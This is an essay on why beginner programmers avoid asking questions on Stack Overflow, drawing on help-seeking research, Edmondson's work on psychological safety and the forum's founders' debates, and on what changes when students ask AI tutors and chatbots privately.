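# Why novices avoid asking questions in expert forums, and what changes when they can ask an AI

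## Asking for help, and what it exposes

Educational psychologists use the term "help-seeking" for what learners do when they get stuck: they notice the difficulty, decide to get help, choose whom or what to ask, and ask. Beginning programmers get stuck constantly. For about fifteen years, the best-known public place for them to ask was Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions without pay, and it gained a reputation for treating beginners harshly. Since late 2022, beginners have also been able to ask an AI assistant, either a general chatbot or a coding agent, and get an answer in ordinary language. *Stack overflow is almost dead*, an article in the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reports that by May 2025 the number of questions posted on Stack Overflow each month had fallen to about its 2009 level. People disagree about whether strict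 forums silenced the beginners who needed them, and about whether asking an AI privately is a good replacement. Both disputes start from the fact that people reveal something about themselves to others when they ask a question.

### One error, three places to ask

Suppose a student in the third week of a Python course wants a program that adds up numbers typed at the keyboard. She writes `total = total + input()`, runs it, types 5, and gets `TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'str'`. The `input()` function returns text even when the user types digits, and Python can't add text to a number. Converting the text first, with `int(input())`, fixes the error. But she doesn't know that Python sorts values into types, or that "str" is short for "string", the programmers' word for text, so she can't understand the message.

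If she posts the error on Stack Overflow, anyone can read it, including her classmates and lecturer, and any registered user can answer. The page stays up under her username, with the date and a score from other users' votes, and search engines can find it for years. Many beginners have already hit this error, so other users will quite likely point her to an older question and close hers to new answers.

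Only the teaching assistant hears a student's question, except in lab sessions, where students at the next desks hear it too. Normally only the assistant replies, and nobody writes anything down. But the assistant knows the student's name, will see her again next week and, in many courses, marks her work. She can also ask only when the assistant is available. Office hours clash with timetables, and in crowded classes the most vocal students get the attention, according to *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026).

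When a student asks an AI assistant a question, no classmate or expert sees it at the time, so none can judge her on the spot. Only the program replies, within seconds and at any hour. But the service keeps a chat log, which people can read later. *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (Rinja, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,709 prompts that 110 students had typed into a course chatbot at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The students had consented, and anyone can now download the collection.

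### Where people drop out

In 1981, Sharon Nelson-Le Gall, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, divided help-seeking into five steps: becoming aware of the need, deciding to seek help, identifying a helper, finding a way to get the help, and reacting to it. She defined it as seeking help "from another person", which doesn't quite describe using an AI assistant, but the steps still apply fairly well. *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies of programming students and lists the problems found at each step when the helper is an AI.

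Some novices never get as far as asking for help. In interviews for *Novices' Learning Barriers When Using Code Examples in Open-Ended Programming* (2021), novices who could not make their program do what they wanted sometimes didn't realise that they needed an example, or that they could ask for one. This can happen without any fear of asking, and a friendlier forum would not help them. Most chatbots wouldn't help either, because they wait for the user to begin.

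Help avoidance in the strict sense belongs to the second step, when the student knows she needs help and does not ask. *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education* (Luik, Naruskov and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of skipping the exercise or writing down any answer at all. *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences* (2024) lists three emotional reasons for not asking, which are fear of appearing incompetent, worry about being a burden, and anxiety about rejection. Students also hold back for other reasons, such as wanting to work the problem out themselves, so a count of unasked questions doesn't show how many were afraid to ask. In *Learner and Instructor Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2025), some learners who were stuck but believed they were on the right track did not want the tool to give them a direct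 answer, because they wanted to feel their effort had paid off. In a study that Xiao and colleagues cite, students who worried more that relying on AI would harm their programming skills reported using it less.

Students choosing a helper have to guess how good the help will be and how the helper will receive the question. They tend to start with sources that take little effort and move to more demanding ones until they have what they need. A student who thinks the teaching assistant is too busy and the forum too hostile may have no one left to ask. She may also pick a capable helper but misjudge what it is for. In one study that Xiao and colleagues review, students gave ChatGPT the entire task in a third of cases without first trying anything themselves.

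Then she has to put the problem into words, which is hard for someone who needs the answer. Knowing the word "type" would help her search for the `input()` error or describe it well, but if she knew it, she would already be close to the solution. Novices writing to AI tutors often leave out either a clear request or the necessary context. Forum readers expect a short piece of code that reproduces the fault and some account of what the asker has tried, while an AI assistant accepts a pasted error message with no question attached. Rinja and colleagues suspect that novices lose something valuable when they no longer have to formulate a public question, but their data come only from chats and can't show whether this is true.

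Dropping out at the last step can be hard to see. A student may nod at the teaching assistant's explanation without following it, or read a curt forum comment and never return. With an AI assistant, the more likely failure is that she accepts a wrong answer and leaves believing she got help, because novices often can't check the answer.

### Help to solve it, or help to have it solved

What a person asks for matters as well as whether she asks. The usual distinction, between instrumental and executive help, comes from Nelson-Le Gall, who reviewed the field in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning* (1986). A learner seeks instrumental help, such as a hint or an explanation, so that she can solve the problem herself. For example, she might ask, "Why won't Python add these two values?" She seeks executive help to have the problem solved for her, as in "Fix this line so that it runs."

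Sorting real requests this way is harder than the definitions suggest. Rinja and colleagues counted a prompt as instrumental if the student asked a question or sought clarification or feedback, and as executive if the student only gave an order or pasted in code, results, assignment text or an error message. By that rule, about 63% of the prompts were executive. But a beginner who pastes in a bare error message may well want to understand it, and the prompt would still count as executive. The chatbot included an explanation in 6,722 of its 9,709 replies, so executive prompts must often have received one too. The course also told students to use the chatbot for parts of some assignments, which will have increased the number of plain orders.

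An AI assistant will generally supply either kind of help on request. An AI tutor is the same sort of program set up for teaching, usually instructed to give hints before answers and sometimes given course materials to draw on. Beacon, a tutor that Gray and Hobbs developed for computing students (*Reducing Barriers to Academic Support*, 2026), retrieves passages from approved teaching materials before replying and favours pseudocode (the steps of a program in near-ordinary language) over finished solutions. An assistant asked to fix the `input()` line would return the corrected line, whereas a tutor might ask what kind of value `input()` produces. But a student can instruct a general assistant to behave as a tutor, which is the skill that Xiao and colleagues try to teach, and a student whose tutor withholds the answer can open ChatGPT in another tab. Xiao and colleagues report that students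 tend to prefer the general tool.

### Psychological safety, and how far it stretches

Writers on hostile forums and on AI helpers often borrow the term "psychological safety". *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999), the standard source, defines it as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members of such a team can ask questions, admit ignorance or make mistakes without expecting the others to humiliate or punish them. Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, distinguished this from permissiveness and from group cohesion, since members of a close-knit team may be especially reluctant to disagree. In her earlier study of hospital teams, a nurse on one team said that nobody was ever afraid to tell the manager about a drug error, while a nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

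For the 1999 study, Edmondson surveyed work teams at an office-furniture maker with about 5,000 employees, and 427 people from 51 teams replied. They rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team." They also rated their team's leader, resources, confidence in its own abilities, and learning behaviour, by which she meant activities such as seeking feedback, asking for help, discussing errors and experimenting. Managers outside each team who received its work rated its learning and its performance separately.

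Members of the same team largely agreed on how safe it was, but teams in the same company differed. Safer teams reported more learning behaviour, with a correlation of 0.80. That figure is probably inflated because the same people rated both in one survey, but the correlation was still 0.60 when outside managers rated learning. When Edmondson entered safety, confidence, resources and coaching into one regression, only safety remained a significant predictor of learning, whichever set of ratings she used. Learning behaviour predicted the managers' ratings of performance, and safety had no significant further effect once learning was in the model. These are correlations from one firm at one time, and a team that learns well may come to feel safe as a result. The learning scale also covers such things as improving work processes and gathering information from customers, so the 0.80 is not a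 correlation between safety and asking questions.

The teams Edmondson studied had fixed members, who shared responsibility for a product and had been on their team for 2.4 years on average. She argued that teammates come to hold similar beliefs about safety because they work under the same conditions and remember the same incidents. A first-time asker on Stack Overflow has no teammates, no leader and no past experience of asking there, and doesn't know who will reply, so she hasn't joined a group whose beliefs she could share. She may still expect, from watching how strangers treat each other there, that asking will make people think less of her ability, and "fear of judgement" is a more exact name for that expectation.

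The theory's account of the risk to one's image does carry over. Edmondson observed that a person who asks for help may appear incompetent, sometimes in front of people who decide on promotions, and her argument doesn't require a team. A forum's regulars, who meet daily and know one another's names, may be closer to a team than its newcomers are. A conversation with an AI assistant involves no group, so calling it psychologically safe can only mean that no audience is present.

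### What a first-time asker meets on Stack Overflow

*At Least I Know Why!* (Ahmed, Farhat and colleagues, 2022), a student paper from the University of Illinois, describes how the site guides new members. They receive an inbox message pointing them to a short tour of the site's rules. When they ask their first question, a form gives advice on each part of the question and searches for similar older ones.

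She can post straight away, since asking requires no reputation. Reputation is the site's points score, which Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?* describes as "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you". Everyone starts with one point. An upvote on a question or answer earns its writer ten points, and an answer that the asker accepts earns fifteen, according to *TEAMS reputation*, Stack Overflow's guide to its private product for firms, which uses the same values as the public site. Downvotes take points away. Users with more points gain more powers over other people's posts. *How does reputation work?*, from Stack Exchange, the network that Stack Overflow belongs to, calls the score part of a user's identity there.

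Other users vote a question up if they find it clear and useful, and down if they find it unclear or badly researched. Votes are anonymous, so the asker sees a total but often no reason for it. For most of the site's history, users needed 15 points to vote up and 125 to vote down, so newcomers received votes before they could cast any. Stack Overflow (2025) announced in November that it had opened voting to all users. Users can also leave comments beneath the question, which are short public notes meant mainly for requesting missing details.

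Stack Overflow's reputation rules are milder than some newcomers imagine. A beginner posting as Member KL on CodeProject, a rival forum, said they had stayed off Stack Overflow for fear of losing "a lot of points" and, with them, every privilege. Reputation can never fall below one, so a newcomer has almost nothing to lose. This is one person's account, but it shows how a score can deter someone who misunderstands how it works. Stack Overflow's staff have conceded, in a post about reputation on the site's discussion board, that the site has "a high barrier to entry".

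Closing a question is the heavier sanction. Experienced users vote to stop it from receiving answers, for example because it is unclear or duplicates an older question. If it is a duplicate, a link to the older question appears at the top. The closed question stays visible, and its writer can edit it and hope that users vote to reopen it. Deletion removes the page from public view.

Only a minority of first questions are closed. Ahmed and colleagues put the share at about 5.5%, which is probably too low because many closed questions are later deleted and then mostly drop out of the public data. Of the users in their sample whose first question was closed, 48.57% posted again. The users least likely to return were those whose question got no votes and no answers, so being ignored may discourage newcomers more than having a question closed. The comparison can't prove this, because people whose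 questions are ignored may differ in other ways from those whose questions are closed.

Some of these rules are changing. On 19 February 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) began letting all users ask for opinions and recommendations, after long insisting on questions with a single right answer. Staff also proposed to stop closing questions. One idea in a Stack Overflow post was to let the asker accept a suggested duplicate, or explain why it doesn't answer the question, before anyone locks the question. The site's regulars objected strongly to the redesign meant to introduce this approach, and the company dropped the redesign, according to Briefly's *Stack Overflow abandons redesign beta after criticism*, a summary of a report in The Register.

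## The dispute over strict forums

The regulars who objected to the redesign were defending a way of running a forum that is older than Stack Overflow. It developed on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web, and on the mailing lists of open-source projects, where anyone could write to a program's developers, who answered without pay and sometimes didn't reply. Defenders of strict forums argue that experts will keep answering only if someone filters out bad questions. Critics argue that this drives away beginners, who can't yet tell a good question from a bad one. Several of the best statements of these arguments came from Stack Overflow's founders and employees, who disagreed with one another.

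### Homework first

Raymond and Moen's *How To Ask Questions The Smart Way* is the best-known statement of the older norm. It first appeared in 2001, and Raymond last revised it in 2014. The guide is for people who want help from "hackers", meaning skilled programmers who enjoy hard problems. Before posting, they should search the forum's archive and the web, read the manual and the FAQ, experiment, and ask a skilled friend. Programmers should also read the source code. The question should mention these attempts and, better still, what the asker learned from them.

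By this standard, the student with the `input()` error would get nowhere with "my program doesn't work." She would do better to post the line that fails, the value she typed, the exact error message, and a sentence on what she found when she searched for it. Raymond and Moen also want her to cut the program down to little more than the fault, partly because she may find it on the way. Joel Spolsky, who founded Stack Overflow with Jeff Atwood, makes a similar point in *Strange and maddening rules* (2018), on his blog Joel on Software. Some programmers explain their code line by line to a rubber duck and often see the mistake before they finish, so preparing a question does teach something. The guide also allows students to ask for hints on coursework but not for whole solutions, which is close to Nelson-Le Gall's distinction between instrumental and executive help.

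Raymond and Moen defend these norms by arguing that plenty of people have the expertise to answer questions but few have the time, and that the best answerers are usually the busiest. Answerers are mostly volunteers, they say, "so we filter ruthlessly". They report that contributors to popular projects have stopped helping altogether because useless e-mail became unbearable. They deny that they despise beginners: "It's OK to be ignorant; it's not OK to play stupid." They also repeatedly call people who skip the homework "losers".

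When questions are answered in public, someone better informed can correct a wrong answer, and the next person with the same problem can find the exchange through a search engine. Answerers also get part of their reward from showing their peers what they know. Raymond and Moen argue that rebukes should be public too, because members keep up a forum's standards by applying them where everyone can see. In their view, a newcomer who asks for criticism by private e-mail has misunderstood how the forum works. They recall forums that banned fault-finding, lost their knowledgeable members and became useless, but they name none of them, so the claim rests on the word of two experienced people.

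The last part of the guide, on how to answer, doesn't fit well with the rest. Raymond and Moen advise answerers to reply privately to a first offender, since there is "no need of public humiliation" for an honest mistake, and a real beginner may not know how to search an archive. But *How To Answer Questions The Smart Way*, a reply from a member of a Linux user group, points out that the guide has roughly ten thousand words on how to ask and fewer than four hundred on how to answer. Although Atwood dislikes lazy questions, he mocked the guide's length and its opening insults in *Don't Ask Us Questions. We'll Just Ignore You*, a post on his blog, Coding Horror.

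The guide advises anyone unsure whether a question will be welcome to send it elsewhere or "refrain from sending it at all". Beginners are nearly always unsure, so a conscientious one who follows this advice may never ask. Careless beginners who haven't read the guide post anyway, and the experts end up seeing more of them.

### Sand and pearls

When Spolsky and Atwood planned Stack Overflow, they had in mind the failure of comp.lang.c, a Usenet group about the programming language C. New undergraduates turned up there every September with the same basic questions. Spolsky recalls that the old-timers were so bored that they wrote lists of frequently asked questions to fend the students off, and the group languished because it catered only to the few who had been there for a decade. The founders decided that beginners had to be welcome on Stack Overflow as long as they did some homework first,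 even if experts got bored and left.

In Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009), Atwood explained who would enforce the rules. He wanted moderators to do as little as possible, so he divided the work into "teeny-tiny slices" and gave them to ordinary users as their reputation grew. Users could flag posts for attention at 15 points, edit anyone's question or answer at 2,000, vote to close questions at 3,000, and vote to delete them at 10,000. Moderators would handle the exceptions and should be "gentle -- but firm" when they intervened. Atwood also asked them to comment often on the posts they acted against, so that members would learn the norms. The essay doesn't recommend harshness, but under this arrangement a newcomer hears about her mistakes from other users, sometimes several at once, and these users are also the experts whose good opinion she wants.

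Two years later, in Stack Overflow's *Optimizing For Pearls, Not Sand* (2011), Atwood was much sterner. The company had already changed the points to favour answers and begun to block people who repeatedly asked poor questions, on the principle that asking was "a privilege, not a right". Now it capped everyone at six questions a day and fifty a month, and stopped deducting a point from users each time they downvoted a question. Atwood argued that questions are as common as sand and excellent answers are as rare as pearls, so the site should look after the people who write those answers.

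Atwood borrowed his best argument from a user called Mark Trapp. Readers can vote down bad answers or write a better one. If the home page is a list of bad questions, though, they can't replace them with good ones and will probably leave. Experts choose what to answer from that list, so bad questions do damage that bad answers don't. He concluded that the site should maximise the happiness of answerers, even if this meant "aggressively downvoting or closing unworthy and uninteresting questions".

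Atwood's own example is awkward for his argument. On Skeptics, a sister site, someone had asked whether torture works as an interrogation technique. Atwood called this a mundane question that anyone could have asked, and praised the superb answer it received. But a user who took him at his word about "uninteresting" questions might have closed it before anyone answered. An expert who has seen the `input()` error two hundred times may find it hard to distinguish a dull question from a poorly made one.

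Joel on Software's *The Stack Overflow Age* (2018) pays more attention than either essay to the people who only read. Spolsky wrote that the site had 1,000 visitors for every person who asked a question, so the founders designed everything for the thousand. Joel on Software's *Stack Overflow is a Wiki* (2008) reports that search engines supplied 81% of the traffic within a few months of the launch. Atwood took the same view as Spolsky in a 2018 essay, writing that the site judges a post mainly by how many other programmers it may help over time. A reader who quotes that essay on the discussion page for Coding Horror's *What does Stack Overflow want to be when it grows up?* pointed out that the site didn't quite follow this principle, because it pinned the asker's chosen answer to the top even though the asker is badly placed to judge.

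*The Puppet Race* (2018) applies this to manners. It is polite to overlook a small fault in a question a friend asks in private, but if strangers will be reading the question for years, somebody ought to correct the fault or warn about it in a comment. An asker who thought she was requesting a favour therefore finds people editing her question.

### One good page against five hundred answers

Some invented numbers show how much each argument matters. Suppose 500 beginners post the `input()` error over several years. Under one policy, an expert spends 12 minutes answering each of them separately. Under the other, an expert spends two hours writing one thorough page, and each time the question comes up again, three users spend a minute each finding that page and closing the new question with a link to it.

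| | Answer everyone separately | Write one page, then link to it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | 500 × 12 minutes = 100 hours | 2 hours |
| Closing duplicates | none | 499 × 3 minutes = about 25 hours |
| Experts' time in all | 100 hours | about 27 hours |

The strict policy saves about 73 hours of experts' time, but if each of the 499 beginners then needs ten extra minutes to work out how someone else's page applies to her program, the beginners lose about 83 hours in total. The policy's defenders can fairly reply that an expert's hour is scarcer than a beginner's. They can also point to a potentially much larger saving for readers. At Spolsky's ratio of 1,000 visitors to each asker, 500 askers correspond to 500,000 readers. If the thorough page saves each reader one minute compared with a hasty answer, that adds up to more than 8,300 hours.

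So most of the benefit goes to readers, and it depends on the page being good and on people finding it. If users close a question by linking to a page about a different problem, the link helps neither the asker nor anyone who later finds her question through a search engine. In *Has StackOverflow Become an Antipattern?*, a former top answerer describes users with high reputations wrongly closing questions as duplicates, which put off both answerers and askers.

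The sum also leaves out what happens to the beginners afterwards. Spolsky worried that unfriendliness was "driving away potential future contributors". If only four of the 499 would each have gone on to spend twenty hours answering other people, but left because of their reception, the site would have lost 80 hours of answers to save 73. Nobody knows how many future contributors are actually lost this way, but the possibility gives even a defender who cares only about the supply of answers a reason to care how newcomers feel. Posting the link with a friendly sentence also takes no longer than posting it with a sneer, provided the person posting it still has the patience.

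### Quality and kindness

In April 2018 the company publicly agreed with its critics. In a post on its blog, *Stack Overflow Isn't Very Welcoming. It's Time for That to Change* (2018), Jay Hanlon wrote that too many people found the site hostile or elitist, especially newer programmers, women, people of colour and others in marginalised groups. (The Register's *if dev == woman then dont_be(asshole)* (2018) discussed his essay alongside a 2016 paper which found that women were 20% of visitors but only 5.8% of active contributors.) Hanlon thought the complaints needed no further proof, because people were reporting how they felt and nobody could tell them they were mistaken. He was right about that, but the complaints don't show how many people felt this way or which of the site's habits had caused it.

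He did describe the habits. Someone asks a question and gets unexplained downvotes and a condescending comment for not saying what she has tried. When somebody answers, another user scolds the answerer for encouraging bad questions. Even if she gets help and thanks the person who gave it, she learns that Stack Overflow regards "please" and "thank you" as noise.

Hanlon didn't blame the regulars, most of whom he called generous and kind. "We trained users to tell other users what they're doing wrong", he wrote, without giving newcomers the guidance to do it right. The company had also given regulars poor tools for reviewing posts and sent mixed messages about whether the site was for experts or for anyone who codes. For years it had ranked inclusion about third among its priorities and assigned almost no staff to it.

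Hanlon's central claim is that quality and kindness don't conflict. Part of this is hard to dispute, since a sarcastic comment about the asker doesn't help someone who finds the page three years later. His planned question form would have separate boxes for what the asker wanted to happen, what happened instead, the shortest code that reproduces the problem, and what she had tried. These boxes cover more or less the homework that Raymond and Moen expect, so the form would keep nearly the same standard without anyone having to tell her off for missing it.

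Hanlon also claimed that a larger and more diverse community produces better pages, but he gave no evidence. Atwood had worried that a flood of weak questions would drive the answerers away, and a general claim about diversity doesn't address that worry. Hanlon was also sad that people got downvotes for posting duplicates, since askers couldn't reasonably be expected to find every older question. He added that laziness was a poor explanation, because searching takes less work than posting. He also wanted people to feel free to answer without having to enforce every rule. These are objections to how the site filtered questions, and they would still apply if everyone were polite. A regular could agree with Hanlon about condescension and still think the site needed the filtering he objected to.

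### When nobody has been rude

Chipps (2019), in *What a very bad day at work taught me*, offered a different diagnosis. Sara Chipps had recently become the company's director of public Q&A, and she began with an experience from her time as an engineering manager there. One Friday afternoon she helped introduce a company policy that she thought was harmless. The engineers objected in what felt like hundreds of chat messages, and she went home feeling attacked. On Sunday she reread the conversation to find out who had been rudest, so that she could tell them. She found that nobody had been rude, but that many people had made sensible arguments against the policy at once and in public.

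Chipps thought this explained a dispute between the company and its users. Newcomers said in the company's survey that the site was caustic and frightening. Regulars asked for examples, and often there was no insult to point to. She wrote that when a question was a duplicate or needed editing, many people would say so, and however neutrally they put it, "a dozen people pointing out your errors feels terrible". A large yellow box then listed those who had voted to close the question, who tended to be experienced engineers the asker respected. The company had already worked on removing unfriendly comments and seen some improvement, but people still felt targeted. Chipps concluded that the fault lay in the process the company had designed for asking and closing questions, which regulars were using as intended.

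This is a more serious criticism than Hanlon's, because good manners alone would not fix the problem. It also implies that Atwood's 2009 arrangement contributed to the problem. He had spread enforcement across thousands of users so that nobody would have to do much, and had asked moderators to explain themselves in comments. Each short, accurate comment is reasonable on its own, but the asker receives all of them. Removing the penalty for downvoting in 2011 probably added to this. A year before Chipps, Xie (2018) complained in *Make the Right / Positive Things Easier to Do than Wrong / Negative Things* that the site made unwelcoming acts as easy as welcoming ones.

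Her evidence is thin, consisting of one bad weekend and some survey comments. A manager whose staff reject her policy is also in a different position from a stranger with a Python error. Pile-ons can't be the whole explanation either, because Ahmed and colleagues found that ignored askers were the least likely to return. But unlike Hanlon, she explained how regulars and newcomers could both be honest when regulars denied being unkind and newcomers said they had been hurt.

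### The regulars answer back

Many regulars thought that the company had cause and effect backwards. In a MetaFilter thread about Hanlon's essay (cgc373, 2018), one commenter quoted a post from Stack Overflow's own discussion board: "Hostility against newbies is borne of terrible newbie questions". The post's writer argued that hostility was inevitable because the company refused to keep bad questions out, sided with the people who asked them, and forced regulars to deal with a constant "stream of garbage".

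This argument makes some sense. A user who has to ask thirty posters in a day which line of their program fails will probably be curter with the last than with the first. The writer and Hanlon both blamed the company, but Hanlon wanted regulars to treat weak questions more gently, while the writer wanted the company to keep those questions from reaching regulars at all. A good enough question form might have partly achieved both.

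Jon Skeet, one of the site's best-known answerers, made a calmer case in *Stack Overflow culture* (2018), a month before Hanlon's essay. He thought that askers and answerers clash mostly because the asker wants to get back to work as fast as possible, while the answerer wants a page that will be useful for years. In an example he invented, an asker writes, "Random keeps giving me the same numbers. Is it broken?" Skeet guesses that the program is probably creating several random-number generators in quick succession, which all take the same starting value from the clock and so produce the same numbers. But he wants to see the code before he says so. If the asker spends ten minutes improving the question and the guess turns out to be right, Skeet will then close the question as a duplicate.

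Skeet could argue that those ten minutes weren't wasted, because the asker has learned to write a clearer question and to search first. But he admits that the asker won't see it that way, even if Skeet has been polite throughout, and may decide the site is full of "traffic cop" moderators who enjoy power. Chipps wrote something similar a year later, but Skeet wanted to keep the standards and thought regulars could be more civil without lowering them. He also believed he had seen more rudeness from askers than from answerers, and said casual visitors miss it because those questions usually end up closed and deleted. This is his impression, and the deletions make it hard to check.

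Bad questions may explain why tired regulars snap at the people who post them, but not why other people never post at all. Several commenters in the MetaFilter thread used Stack Overflow constantly and had never asked a question there. One wrote that someone else had usually asked the question already and "got to be the target of all the snark". Another, who had contributed once or twice, expected never to "clear the self-censorship bar". They hadn't provoked anyone with bad questions of their own, but they had seen what happened to other people. They chose to comment in a thread about an unpleasant website, so their accounts don't show how common this reluctance was.

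The same commenters also partly support the defenders. Spolsky and Atwood had built the site for later readers like them, and most of them valued it. Others in the thread were less satisfied as readers. One reckoned that about half the time, the question most useful to them was one that users had closed.

### Who the forum is for

Much of the dispute arises because the two sides have different users in mind, and even Stack Overflow's founders disagreed about whom the site was for. On 20 April 2018, Atwood (2018) tweeted that it was for professionals and enthusiasts and "was never designed for people just starting out", and he compared the difference to that between a community college and primary school. Minutes earlier, he had tweeted that true beginners needed hands-on mentoring, a shared screen or a voice call, and a practice area without downvotes. Three days later, Spolsky recalled in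 a published account that he and Atwood had agreed to welcome beginners from the start. To make this clear, Spolsky had once asked how to move the turtle in Logo, a programming language that children learn.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, since both men accepted a simple question if the asker had made an effort. Atwood had defended simple questions on those grounds when Spolsky's turtle question caused an argument. But one respondent to the company's survey, who had twelve years' experience, objected that complete beginners may not know to look for documentation, or understand it when they find it. Requiring research first therefore keeps out complete beginners and admits only those with some experience.

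If Atwood was right about the site's purpose, turning such a student away is not a failure. A commenter on Coding Horror's discussion page describes the site as a kind of peer review, in which askers should imagine they are writing to colleagues in another division whom they have never met. The commenter suggests that anyone who wants a school should go elsewhere. But search engines sent everyone to the site. Hanlon's admission about mixed messages matters because a beginner who arrived from Google had no way of knowing that the site wasn't meant for teaching.

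PHP Delusions' *How to make Stack Overflow a nice place* proposes separating help for beginners from reference pages for other readers. Beginners would get help with their own programs in an ordinary forum, hidden from search engines, where volunteers answer whatever they like and suggested duplicates aren't binding. Google would index only a separate, edited library. This wouldn't solve the shortage of answerers, because someone would still have to answer questions about the same `input()` error repeatedly, and someone else would have to turn the best reply into a library page.

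### Strict without humiliating

The other real disagreement is whether a forum can hold newcomers to a standard without shaming them. Raymond and Moen doubted it. They wrote of forums that forbid fault-finding, "Exaggeratedly friendly (in that fashion) or useful: Pick one." Hanlon and Skeet thought people could make the same corrections in a kinder tone. Chipps thought tone was not enough and that the company had to change how many people delivered the correction and who could see it.

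*Moderation, quality control and being "welcoming"* (2020) divides "strictness" on the Stack Exchange sites into five parts: the existence of rules, their content, how the system announces a violation, how other users explain and enforce the rules, and plain bad behaviour. A critic can object to any one of these and accept the rest. Neither Hanlon nor Chipps wanted a forum without rules. Hanlon objected mostly to how users enforced them, and Chipps to how the system announced violations.

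*The meristocracy theory of community* (2019) points out that once a member has earned all the powers that reputation brings, further votes stop mattering and the site works much more like an aristocracy. Newcomers have to satisfy established members who apply the rules and no longer need anything from them. This gatekeeping can be fair or unfair, but it leaves an asker with little recourse against a wrong decision.

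The defenders could achieve their aims without much of what the critics disliked. Later readers need a correct page, which an edit or an accurate link to an older answer can give them without a remark about the person who asked. Answerers need fewer weak questions on the list, and a form or a private note might achieve that before anyone else sees the question. The remaining argument for correcting people publicly is that bystanders learn the standards by watching, but watching also made some of them reluctant to ask.

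## The dispute over AI as a private helper

People can ask an AI assistant questions without anyone else watching. Supporters think this frees people to ask when they would otherwise have stayed silent. Critics think beginners lose several things by asking in private and are poorly placed to notice the loss. Neither group denies that asking a machine is more comfortable, but they disagree about whether the discomfort of asking in public came with any benefits.

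### A helper with no audience

Supporters start from the fact that nobody else sees a question put to an AI. In summer 2023, CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, gave about 70 students an AI tutor called the CS50 Duck. *Teaching CS50 with AI*, by Liu, Zenke and colleagues, quotes a student who loved that it answered "without ego and without judgment", however stupid the question. Nearly all the feedback was positive, which is unsurprising because the survey wasn't anonymous and went to the people who had built the tool. Still, a student who only wanted to be polite had no need to mention judgement. Participants in Gray and Hobbs's evaluation of Beacon generally felt comfortable asking lecturers for help, yet 62.5% of them sometimes avoided asking when they needed it.

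A learner can also ask an AI as many follow-up questions as she likes. The student with the `input()` error could ask what a type is, then what "operand" means, and then for a simpler version of the whole explanation. Few people would ask that much of a busy teaching assistant. One of Gray and Hobbs's participants described asking an AI to explain a sentence in its own answer, and the CS50 student praised the Duck's "inhuman level of patience".

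Asking a person also takes up their time, and the asker may feel she owes them something for it. Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI assistant Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One who now asked Claude instead said, "I don't feel bad about taking my colleague's time". Another asked far more questions than before and took 80 to 90% of them to Claude. These are skilled professionals talking about their employer's product, so their accounts are weak evidence about novices. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (Hou, Man and colleagues, 2025) quotes a computing student who made a similar point. She said that with a person you have to read their tone and work out whether they are in a rush, but with ChatGPT "you don't have to be polite."

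Supporters also value that students can get help when they need it. Liu and colleagues wanted to come close to providing one teacher for every student, available at all times. CS50's free online version has more than 5 million registrants, and often the only humans they can turn to are other students. Without the Duck, someone working alone at midnight would probably have no help.

Asking an AI is only partly private, though. People nearby don't hear the question, but they can see that a student is using AI, and some disapprove. *Stuck in a Spiral* (Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 computing students, who described closing tabs and dimming their screens to hide their AI use. One felt "caught red-handed" when a neighbour noticed. Some felt ashamed even when the course allowed AI. A student who used to worry that asking a question would make her look stupid may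 now worry that asking an AI will make her look lazy, at least when others can see her screen.

### Writing the question

The critics' best-known argument, the one behind Spolsky's rubber duck, is that a person learns by preparing a question for someone else. In *Rubber Duck Problem Solving*, Atwood made the same case for explaining the problem to "an imaginary someone". Tim Post, a former community manager at Stack Overflow, told the podcast SE Radio that many people trying to write the perfect question collected enough evidence to solve the problem themselves and never posted the question.

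Raymond and Moen advise people to cut a program down before asking strangers for help with it. If the student with the `input()` error did this, she might see that `total + 5` works while `total + input()` fails, which would bring her close to the cause. If she pastes the error message into an AI assistant instead, she gets a corrected line without having to cut the program down.

Many students ask an AI for help without explaining their problem. *Patterns of Student Help-Seeking When Using a Large Language Model-Powered Programming Assistant* (2023) analysed queries from 49 students using a tool that gave them a box for describing their problem. At least once, 41 of them wrote little or nothing of their own in the box, and 12 did so in more than half their queries. Students seeking debugging help often mentioned neither the error nor the result they had expected.

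This shows that students write less for a machine, not that they learn less. They may not need the stranger either, since Atwood's listener is imaginary. A student could get the same benefit by explaining her code to a toy or by writing a careful prompt. One instructor interviewed by Gu, Santo and colleagues for *To Police or to Guide* (2026) shows beginners how to write such a prompt. The beginners give the AI their code and the error message, and tell it to ask them questions instead of saying what is wrong.

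But a student has to choose to do this, whereas a strict forum more or less forces her to. CS50's staff seem to have recognized this, because they limited how often students could question their AI tutor. Each student has ten "hearts", uses one per question and regains one every three minutes. This kept costs down, but Liu and colleagues also hoped it would make students think before asking, since formulating precise questions is "essential in learning itself".

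Post's account also supports the other side. He said people held back from posting because they weren't sure they had searched enough. A person who solves her problem while drafting a question doesn't post it, and neither does a person who loses her nerve. The forum's records therefore can't show how often having to write a good question taught people and how often it only deterred them.

### Listeners who didn't ask

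When one student asks a question aloud, others may find out that they needed the answer too. For *Understanding Computing Instructors' Perceptions of Student Sense of Belonging*, Kanchi, Luo and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine instructors of introductory computing courses at large American public universities. One said that students at his open office hours overhear a question and realise, "oh shoot, I actually had the same question."

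Supporters can answer that a silent student with the same question can now ask an AI herself and get a reply about her own program. But she can do this only if she already knows she has the question. A student told Hou and colleagues that conversations with people gave him knowledge he wasn't "really intending to get", and he doubted that ChatGPT could do the same.

Teachers also learn nothing from private questions they don't see. If forty students each ask a chatbot about the `input()` error, the lecturer may not discover that the lecture on types failed unless someone reads the logs.

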